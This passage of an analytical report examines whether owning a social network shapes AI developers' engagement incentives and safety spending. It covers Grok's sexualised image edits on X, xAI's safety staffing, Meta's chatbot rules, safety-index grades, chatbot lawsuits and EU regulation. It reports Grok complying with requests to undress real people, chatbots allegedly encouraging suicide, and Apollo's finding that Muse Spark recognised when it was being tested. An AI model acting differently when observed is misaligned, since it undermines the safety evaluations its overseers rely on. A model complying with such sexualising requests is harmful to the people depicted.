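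The reporters also obtained a waiver in which xAI asked staff to accept exposure to sexual and violent content. The waiver alone is ambiguous, because a company would also need people to look at such material to train a filter against it. The claim that xAI wanted Grok to take part in sexual conversations rests on the employees' accounts. The employees had good reason to be unhappy with the work, since Business Insider (2025) had already reported that some xAI workers had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

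None of this required a social network. The companions ran in Grok's own app, and Chai had tested rewards for longer conversations without owning a social network. In the earlier economic model, a standalone developer also gains something from a more eager chatbot.

### Image editing comes to X

X mattered much more to what happened next. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), xAI's image and video generator, Grok Imagine, launched in 2025 as part of a standalone app that made it somewhat harder to use real people's photographs. On X, people were already asking Grok to undress women in photographs. One employee estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time, and a June post drawing attention to the problem got more than 27 million views.

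On 29 December 2025, X added a feature that let users alter real photographs. Anyone could reply to a stranger's picture with a request, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. X supplied both the photographs and an audience that often included the person in the picture.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of the sexualised requests people made on X, reports that 54.1% of them involved a change into a sexualised outfit and 25.5% involved effects or props, such as making someone look wet. Users often reached a sexual image through a series of small edits, so a filter that checks each request separately could approve every step.

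X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities, according to two of the Post's sources. X usually found child abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known images, which would have no match for a newly edited picture. Two people also said that X's safety staff struggled to find out which xAI team to contact, which suggests that the merged company combined its products faster than it coordinated its safety staff.

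### How many sexualised images were there?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that a CCDH spokesperson also described the sample as manually reviewed.

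With a sample that large, chance hardly affects the estimate of 3 million. The estimate for children rests on 101 images, so chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Different judgments about what counts as sexualised, or who looks under 18, could move either figure further. The counts also don't show how many images depicted real people who hadn't consented. CCDH has long criticised Musk, but a second analysis found a problem of similar size.

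The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of Grok's images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. CCDH's figure works out at about 270,000 a day, but it includes images of men and children.

### Downloads, restrictions and Musk's replies

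Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, according to figures the Post published from the research firm Sensor Tower. Grok had been dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps. Dodds reported in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* that it was sixth in the United States by early February.

The image feature probably contributed to this rise, but it's unclear from the figures how much, because the scandal also gave Grok worldwide publicity and Musk was promoting a new model at the same time. Downloads also don't measure how many people kept using Grok. However, SpaceX's own count of people using Grok's features rose by almost a third in the first three months of 2026, so at least some of the growth seems to have lasted beyond January.

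X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to The Independent. X said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. But the Post found that Americans could still make such images in the app. Common Sense Media's testers could still get revealing fakes from a free account on 15 January. That day, 29% of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner.

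Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His denial covers naked children, whereas CCDH had counted sexualised images, so both could be right. He said Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, blamed any failures on "adversarial hacking" of its prompts, and promised immediate fixes. He also said that in the United States Grok would allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults. As criticism mounted, he boasted about Grok's app ranking and its heavy growth in use.

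### How many people worked on safety?

Two people told the Post that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. According to a summary by Herald Business, The Information reported in June 2026 that the team had about six members late in 2025 and had shrunk since.

Both counts could be right if the team grew late in the year, or they could describe different groups. The Post's figure covers a team focused on major harms such as cyberweapons, while other staff worked on product safety and model behaviour. Three senior employees in these areas announced their departures in early December 2025, weeks before X launched the editing feature. xAI advertised new safety jobs after the scandal, but if The Information's account is correct, it didn't hire enough people to replace those who left. xAI has not published a headcount that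 would resolve the uncertainty.

One former employee, Devin Kim, has spoken under his own name. Kim, an engineer who joined in 2024, alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes his lawsuit, which says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Kim's supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted Musk's directives. In October 2026, Kim told a New York City Council hearing that his boss had called ensuring AI safety useless because AI would "kill us all anyway" (Kang, *xAI Safety*, 2026). A SpaceX manager at the hearing said she didn't know about his dismissal.

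Kim is suing the company and now runs an AI safety nonprofit, so he isn't a neutral witness. His complaints were also mainly about weapons and discrimination, not sexual images. But his account of Musk conflicts with the simplest version of events, in which Musk wanted less safety and his staff obeyed.

### How much of Grok's use is sexual?

In June 2026 The Information reported that sexual and other adult uses, including images, videos and role-play, accounted for "well over half" of Grok's traffic, according to *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think* (Bell, 2026). The claim came from two former employees, who said that people even sent sexual requests to Grok's coding model because it was cheaper.

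Two people are a weak basis for such a precise claim, and the word "traffic" doesn't specify what they counted. If 10 people each request 40 sexual images while 90 people each ask four ordinary questions, sexual requests make up 53% of the total, though only 10% of the users made them. Image generation inflates request counts in this way. According to Herald Business, SpaceX's prospectus gives a figure of 10 billion images a month for early 2026, or about 85 for each monthly user of Grok's features.

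At CCDH's rate of 4.6 million images in 11 days, Grok would post about 12.5 million images a month on X, roughly one in 800 of SpaceX's total. The two figures cover different periods, and SpaceX's may include drafts that nobody saw. Even so, most of Grok's images were probably made outside X's public feed, although the ones posted there caused most of the scandal.

### From images to coding

In August 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, for $60 billion. Musk told its staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026), which summarises the account of five anonymous insiders. In October he said that Grok Bot, the company's AI agent, would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and other companies' image and music models (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*).

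In November the company laid off most of the Grok Imagine team, about 60 people, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. A few stayed to keep the tool running while the company focused on coding and Grok Bot, according to TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November. According to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. Virginia also cites published instructions for Grok, which stated that it should "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. The company replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. New Mexico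 sued on 1 December, naming Musk personally and alleging that the companies had ignored years of warnings, according to Vikram Singh (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*.

The Virginia and Oregon complaints draw heavily on earlier news reports, so their claims about xAI's motives add little independent evidence. The published instructions are stronger evidence because xAI wrote them.

### The network, the owner or the need for users?

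Comparing Grok on X with Grok's own app gives the best evidence that owning X mattered. Musk controlled both, and xAI trailed its rivals equally in both, so neither fact can explain a difference between them. The early image app made it harder to use real photographs, while Grok on X edited them on command. Common Sense Media also found that the @grok account had weaker content rules than the app and ended replies with questions that kept people on X.

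This comparison has limits, since products from one company can differ just because separate teams built them at different times. The difference also reversed in mid-January, when X restricted edits of real people that Americans could still make in the app. Abuse on X was visible to its victims, regulators and advertisers, which may be why the company acted there first. Owning the network seems to have made the harm worse and then given xAI a reason to limit it, as we would expect from the economic argument about harms that an owner bears. The restrictions came only after the damage and under heavy political pressure, so they are weak evidence that ownership makes a developer careful.

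Musk's preferences explain other parts of the record better than owning X does. He publicly described trying to change Grok's politics, and staff reported that he promoted active seconds and supervised Ani. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of his children, told the Post that he would message engineers to make Grok more "based". She is suing xAI and is in a custody dispute with him, but her account fits his public remarks. Musk could have done all of this at an AI company that didn't own a social network.

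xAI's changing priorities fit a late entrant's need for users. The company promoted companions and image tools while Grok was well behind ChatGPT, then cut the image team once coding looked more promising. It owned X throughout, so ownership alone can't explain the change. The lawsuits and the cost of making images may also have made Grok Imagine less attractive. But many other developers started late and didn't release a chatbot that plays a jealous girlfriend, so commercial pressure doesn't explain why xAI chose this way to grow.

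On this evidence, owning X probably explains how the abuse spread more than why xAI wanted sexual content. Musk's preferences and the need for users are harder to separate, because he decided how the company would respond to being behind. Internal records could help:

| What to find out | Would point to the network | Would point to Musk's preferences | Would point to the need for users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
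| Why X launched image editing in December | Forecasts of more posts or advertising on X | A request from Musk that staff advised against | Forecasts of more Grok downloads or subscriptions |
| What "user active seconds" measured | Time reading Grok's replies on X | A measure he kept after staff showed it was misleading | Time in the Grok app, judged against ChatGPT |
| Who relaxed the rules on sexual material | Managers responsible for X's growth | Musk, against commercial advice | Grok's product managers, citing rivals' lead |

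Researchers could check whether any of this changed Grok's weights by using the programming-interface test described earlier to compare versions from before and after the summer of 2025. If the later version were much more willing to flirt or prolong a conversation, training would be the likely cause. To connect that change to X, they would also need to know whether xAI had used posts or reactions from the network in training.

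## Do profits from a social network raise or lower spending on safety?

Advertising profits could pay for an AI lab's safety work and free the lab from chasing users. But managers who spend those profits on AI have to show shareholders a return, and the quickest way to do that is to build a model that keeps people on the network or helps sell more advertising.

A company that uses profits from one line of business to pay for another is making what economists call a cross-subsidy. Meta and Google have large profits they could use this way, but X does not.

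### What would the money buy?

Safety staff are cheap relative to AI companies' budgets. If 100 safety researchers cost $1 million a year each, the total of $100 million would be about 2% of what SpaceX's AI segment spent on research and development in 2025, and less than 0.1% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. xAI reportedly had a safety team of two or three people for most of 2025, but its budget was large enough to pay for more.

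Computing power is harder to spare, because safety tests need the same chips as training and serving paying customers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control AI far more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got it. OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

Delaying a release can cost even more. Suppose a new model will bring in $500 million a month, and the safety team wants three more months to test it. Waiting would cost $1.5 billion in income. A standalone lab with $1 billion in the bank that loses $400 million a month would run out of money before the tests ended, while a lab whose parent owns a social network could wait if the network's profits covered its losses. But if the model would also earn the network $200 million a month, the delay would cost the parent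 $2.1 billion.

A standalone lab can also get money from investors, as Anthropic did when it raised $30 billion in February 2026. A rich parent company therefore helps a lab most when investors lose interest in AI.

A parent company's support may not last, either. In *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997), the economist Owen Lamont found that oil companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses after the price of oil collapsed in 1986. The cuts fell mainly on units that the rest of the company had been subsidising. An AI lab funded by advertising profits could face similar cuts if advertising slumped, and its safety work might be among the easiest to postpone.

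### X does not pay for Grok

SpaceX's AI segment, which includes both X and xAI, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. Providing its services cost $2.2 billion. That left about $1.0 billion for everything else, but research and development alone cost $5.1 billion. SpaceX reports an operating loss of $6.4 billion for the segment, and it spent a further $12.7 billion on data centres and other capital projects.

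X could have supported a much smaller lab. In 2023, when the segment spent only $186 million on research and development, it earned $1.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and a few other costs. Those earnings equal about a quarter of research spending in 2025.

Grok's cross-subsidy came from SpaceX's satellite internet business, which made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, enough to cover about 70% of the AI segment's loss. SpaceX also raised money from lenders and investors. xAI could have had the same support without owning X.

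The segment's finances have since changed, mostly because it sells computing capacity. Anthropic's payments to use xAI's data centres come to $1.25 billion a month at the full rate, so three months' payments exceed what the segment earned in all of 2025. The segment's revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), advertising brought in $538 million of that, or 7%. The company attributed the growth mainly to cloud agreements, its purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok.

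The losses have shrunk too. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion that quarter, including $2.37 billion from satellite internet (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). The rocket and AI businesses together must have made about $0.4 billion. In the first quarter, the AI segment alone had lost $2.5 billion.

Renting out computers gives xAI no reason to make Grok more engaging, since Anthropic pays the same however long people talk to Grok. But if Anthropic or another customer would rent a chip for $3 an hour, each hour that xAI uses it to test Grok for safety costs $3 in lost rent. The segment's $16.4 billion of capital spending in that quarter also shows that xAI still spends far more than it earns.

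### Can Meta and Google afford to be patient?

Meta's social networks pay for its AI. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that advertising brought in $63.1 billion of the company's $64.6 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, at $127.6 billion. Search and related advertising brought in $63.4 billion and cloud computing $30.7 billion. YouTube's advertising is part of the remaining $33 billion or so, along with subscriptions and devices, so it supplied at most about a quarter of the total. Google could therefore fund its AI work without owning a social network.

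Both companies are nevertheless spending more cash than they bring in. Their free cash flow, the cash from operations minus capital spending, was negative, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) and Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). The operating profit figures are from Meta (2026) and Xinhua.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Meta | Alphabet |
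| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $64.6 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Operating profit | $13.0 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Capital spending | $34.9 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$2.1 billion | −$9.1 billion |

A profitable company can still run short of cash, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over several years but the company has to pay the builders right away. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from selling shares and $28.7 billion from notes, a form of debt, during the quarter. It needed to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of the year to meet its plan, which Fortune put at up to $205 billion. Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion.

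Neither Meta nor Google is in financial danger, and either could build fewer data centres. But a lab that needs outside money has to satisfy the people who provide it. A cross-subsidy should relieve that pressure, but the two companies may now feel more of it. Their managers have more reason than they did a few years ago to ask what each AI product earns.

Part of Meta's fall in profit came from the cost of past harm. In August 2026 it settled lawsuits by American states over the protection of young people, taking a $9.89 billion charge equal to about three quarters of the operating profit it reported that quarter, according to 정 (2026), in *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진*. Without the charge, operating profit would have been about $22.9 billion, higher than a year earlier.

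A bill of that size gives a network's owner a reason to be careful, but it usually arrives years after the decisions that caused it. By then, the managers who made those decisions may have collected their bonuses and left.

### How advertising reaches a chatbot

Meta can make money from conversations with its chatbot without showing advertisements in them. Since 16 December 2025 it has used what people tell Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its networks. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to choose advertisements. People can't opt out, though the change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

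Information also flows the other way. PYMNTS's *Meta Builds Personal AI Around User Data* reports that logging in to the Meta AI app automatically connects a person's Facebook and Instagram accounts. Muse Spark, the model Meta released in April 2026, can recommend products and track prices.

Meta has an incentive to learn what people want to buy, which is different from an incentive to keep them talking. Suppose a woman sees 200 advertisements a month at one cent each. If she tells the chatbot that she is looking for a tent, 50 of those advertisements might sell for three cents instead, and Meta would earn an extra dollar. A developer with no network would have to show her about 33 advertisements inside the chatbot, at three cents each, to earn as much.

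A developer in Meta's position could gain by training its chatbot to ask questions that reveal what people want to buy. These questions might be useful to a user, since the chatbot can recommend a better tent if it knows her budget. But she can't easily tell whether it asked for her sake or for an advertiser's. Meta hasn't published any evidence that it rewards its models for drawing out such information.

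Advertising can also improve without more screen time. In the third quarter of 2026 Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier, and the average price rose by 14%. AI that raises the price by matching people to products creates less pressure to build a chatbot that keeps people talking than AI that raises the number of advertisements shown, though it reduces privacy. X has taken a similar approach. In July 2026 it began testing a version of Grok that advises advertisers on their campaigns, according to *X adds Grok-powered insights to Ads Manager* (Hutchinson, 2026).

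Standalone developers have made opposite choices about advertising. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for Americans on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It labels the ads and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers. It said that the ads would not influence those answers and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would stay free of ads, partly because they would give the company a reason to maximise engagement.

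Either company could go back on these promises. But the two companies have made different promises even though neither owns a social network, which suggests that how a developer makes money affects its incentives at least as much as whether it owns a network.

### Which companies do more for safety?

The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A (4 points) to F (0 points). Four of the six areas appear below, but the overall score is the average of all six.

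| Company | Social network | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | None | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | B |
| OpenAI | None | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | YouTube | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | C− |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | None | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F |
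| Alibaba Cloud | Borderline: its parent owns the video site Youku | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | D− |
| xAI | X | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | None | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | None | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

Among the five American companies, the two without a social network come first and second. They average 2.47, compared with 1.33 for Google, Meta and xAI. But Z.ai and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France also lack a large network, and they score badly. Including them lowers the average for companies without a network to 1.32, almost the same as the 1.33 for companies with one. The result depends on whether the French and Chinese companies belong in the comparison. Leaving them out makes the companies more alike in law and language, but it also removes the evidence that developers without a network can neglect safety.

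The image scandal on X contributed to xAI's F for current harms, but it can't account for the company's low overall score. If xAI had received a C in that area instead, its average would have been about a third of a point higher, at just under 1, and still well below Meta's.

### How far can the grades be trusted?

The experts worked mostly from public documents, so a secretive company with good safety practices would look much like a negligent one. The institute acknowledges this and says it can't check whether companies' own reports are true. It sent the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but xAI, which had taken part in previous editions, did not.

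The experts each decided how to weight the indicators, and not all of them graded every area. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a gap as small as the one between OpenAI and Google reflects broad agreement or one strict reviewer. The overall score also counts sharing information as much as preventing current harm. Someone who cared mainly about children's use of chatbots might rank the companies differently.

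Other ratings don't provide a fully independent check on the index. SaferAI, a nonprofit, publishes its own ratings of companies' safety frameworks. The institute's own experts graded that part of the index, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. If the two rankings agreed, it might be because they share the same mistakes.

The index is better evidence for large differences than for small ones. Meta and Anthropic are more than a full grade apart, and the written reasons for their grades explain much of that gap.

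### Frameworks, tests and staff

A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do if a model becomes dangerous, such as delaying the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The integrated developers Google, Meta and xAI all have one. Among the standalone developers, Anthropic and OpenAI have one but Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral do not, so the integrated developers do better on this simple count.

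The companies' safety plans differ in who can enforce them. Anthropic has an officer responsible for its framework and has promised outside reviews. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers. The reviewers couldn't tell who at Google has the authority to stop a release, and they found that Meta's board has no stated power over releases. xAI's framework names no decision-maker, so crossing one of its danger thresholds has no definite consequence.

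Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what their rivals do. Competition between developers explains this better than owning a social network does, because Anthropic and OpenAI, which don't own one, retreated as well.

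Testing before release is patchy at all nine companies. None of them ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute examined. In such a trial, researchers give the model to some people but not others, then compare how well the two groups perform a stand-in for a dangerous task. OpenAI had the broadest tests, but its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished. Google pays its outside testers and says the payment doesn't depend on what they find.

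Meta's tests of Muse Spark show that the effect of safety testing depends heavily on what a company does with the results. Meta reported that the model refused 98% of requests in a test about biological weapons. But the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

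A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it does with real users. Meta found early evidence that this affected a small number of its tests, decided that it was "not a blocking concern for release", and launched the model. Meta published the finding, which let outsiders judge the decision. Its profits could easily have paid for a longer investigation, so lack of money doesn't explain why it went ahead.

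Staff numbers would be a more direct measure of spending, but companies rarely give them. The institute asked each company how many people worked mainly on technical safety research, and only Z.ai gave a figure (more than ten). The others that replied listed teams or research projects without headcounts. Such lists don't show how much a company spends, since a large company can have many teams with few people in each.

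Profits don't seem to protect safety teams. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products, according to The Information. Meta made a profit of $39 billion that year, about two thirds more than the year before. The staff may have continued some safety work in their new teams, but they no longer had managers whose main job was to argue for it.

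### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which he had obtained. The rules ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. They allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, give false medical information in some circumstances, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

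Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages about romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them, and said they were mistakes that contradicted its policies. But its legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Within weeks, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. Meta then said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

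These rules are unusually direct evidence about training, because they guided the people who judged the chatbots' answers. If a contractor follows a rule that allows flirtatious replies to children, the contractor's ratings won't train the reward model to give those replies low scores. However, the document doesn't include Meta's reasons for choosing such permissive rules.

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg had pushed his staff to loosen restrictions on Meta's chatbots to make them more engaging. According to the Journal, he told them that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. If he said this, he saw chatbots as the next contest between social networks, and a company without a network would have had less reason to see them that way. Meta denied that he had resisted adding safeguards.

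Meta made $62 billion in profit in 2024, so it could have paid for stricter rules, better ways of checking users' ages and a long delay. The case is strong evidence that a rich parent doesn't automatically make a lab careful. It is weaker evidence that advertising profits made Meta less careful, since poorer companies made similar mistakes.

### Is Google a counterexample?

Comparing Google with Meta suggests that owning a social network does not greatly reduce a company's safety effort, since both own one but Meta's grades for risk assessment and current harms are well below Google's. Google matches OpenAI in those two categories, and its score of 2.01 is closer to OpenAI's 2.28 than OpenAI's is to Anthropic's 2.66. Google has also funded published safety research for years, which fits the prediction that outside profits can support work with no immediate return.

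However, Google's example covers only some of the ways ownership might matter. YouTube supplies a minority of its revenue, and people mostly use Gemini in its own app, in search and in office software, rather than in public arguments under videos. If the danger comes from putting a chatbot into a feed, Google has been less exposed than xAI or Meta. Google also bought DeepMind in 2014 from founders who already took the risks of advanced AI seriously, so part of its safety work may reflect the lab it bought.

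Google's record with companion chatbots is less reassuring. The index's reviewers held the lawsuits over Character.AI against Google, which had hired that company's founders.

### Harm without a social network

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk to chatbots that play friends, lovers and fictional characters. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. That August, Google hired the founders and licensed the company's technology for a reported $2.7 billion. Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in October.

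Sewell died well before Character.AI added a feed to its app in August 2025, so his death is still an example from a chatbot company without a social network. The company's record since then is not as clean an example. It barred people under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with several families.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, pending court approval. The company said user data would move with the platform, except data from people under 18.

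OpenAI faces similar accusations. Florida sued it in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. Raine's parents allege that the company weakened its safeguards over time. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has decided the states' claims.

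Even if the courts reject some of these claims, companion apps such as Character.AI and Chai depended on long conversations, so they faced pressure to keep users talking even without a feed. Investors in a young company may also value growth more than profit. Owning a social network could still add to the pressure.

### Does a rich owner have more to lose?

Character.AI's small sale price points to an argument in favour of integrated developers. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so one with few assets may take too little care.

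Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of causing $500 million in damage, and a $20 million safety programme would remove the risk. A company worth $5 billion expects to save $50 million in damages by paying for the programme, so it pays. A start-up worth $50 million can lose only $50 million however much harm it does, so it expects to save only $5 million and doesn't pay.

A profitable network gives its owner more to lose in lawsuits, and so more reason to spend on safety. Meta could pay a $9.89 billion settlement, while most standalone start-ups could not. But this incentive works only if managers expect victims to sue and win, and Meta's rules on romantic chats with children suggest that some large companies either don't expect that or don't think about it in time. OpenAI and Anthropic are also now worth far more than any damages courts have awarded against a chatbot maker, so the incentive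 depends more on a company's size than on whether it owns a network.

### Too few companies to find the cause

Among the five American companies in the index, the two standalone developers rank highest. If owning a network made no difference, this would still happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two companies out of five. Most researchers would want stronger evidence than that, even if the grades were perfectly accurate.

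The companies also differ in many ways besides whether they own a social network. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic with safety as a stated purpose, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Meta and xAI each have a founder with enough votes to overrule other shareholders. Meta released most of its earlier models for anyone to download, which makes some safeguards easier to remove. Any of these differences might explain the grades as well as owning a social network does, and five companies are too few to separate the effects of each.

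Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because its history and founder stay the same. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both owned a social network throughout, so ownership alone can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. OpenAI closed the Sora feed during the same period, and its grade fell from C+ to C. This is weak evidence that running the feed had made OpenAI safer, because the experts were also grading dozens of other things and one of them had joined the panel since the previous edition.

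Spending records could be better evidence than grades. A company could publish the share of its computing that goes to safety tests, how many people do the work, and how often a safety team's objection delays a release. If those figures rose and fell with advertising profits, the cross-subsidy would be affecting safety work. If they fell whenever the network missed its engagement targets, the pressure would be coming from the network. None of the five American companies publishes all of these figures.

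## Which rules or company arrangements could change the incentives?

No law in the European Union or the United States forbids developers from training a chatbot on likes, clicks or minutes of use. European regulators have begun to challenge the use of such signals in social media feeds, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to record what they train a model to optimise. Other remedies target the data, the money, or the owner's control over staff and priorities.

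| Rule | Route it acts on | Owners of networks it binds | Does it limit the reward signal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Digital Services Act | Rewards, control over launches | X, Meta, Google, ByteDance | Perhaps for feeds; untested for chatbots |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Data | Meta, Google, ByteDance | No |
| EU AI Act | Rewards | Any that offers a general-purpose model in the EU | No, but developers must document it |
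| US state chatbot laws | Finished product | Any with a chatbot that fits the definition | No |
| China's 2022 algorithm rules | Rewards | ByteDance, Tencent | They ban models that induce addiction |

### Europe's investigation of Grok on X

The Digital Services Act sets its strictest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these services must assess how their design, including their recommender systems, could spread illegal content or harm users' health, among other risks. They must then take effective steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. They must also carry out a risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A breach can lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

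In January 2026, after the image scandal, the Commission began to investigate whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the network, and whether it had sent in the required report beforehand, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also extended an older investigation of X's feed to cover its switch to a recommender based on Grok, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

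Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is legally either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. If the Commission agrees, it could require changes to Grok, because the Act's remedies include testing and adapting algorithms. Those changes might extend to how xAI trains the version of Grok on X, but the Commission has not yet used the Act that way.

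Putting a chatbot inside a large network can therefore bring it under rules that would not apply to a separate app. But the regulatory gap between integrated and standalone developers has narrowed. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), so OpenAI now has similar duties to assess risks.

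The Grok investigation was still open in early December 2026, just over ten months after it began. By then xAI had laid off most of the team behind the image generator. X responds to some decisions. The Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025 over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, and in July 2026 approved X's plan for complying with the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). But the fine didn't concern what the feed or Grok optimises for.

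### Can a regulator rule out viewing time?

The European Commission's case against TikTok comes closer to regulating a reward. On 6 November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major network's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

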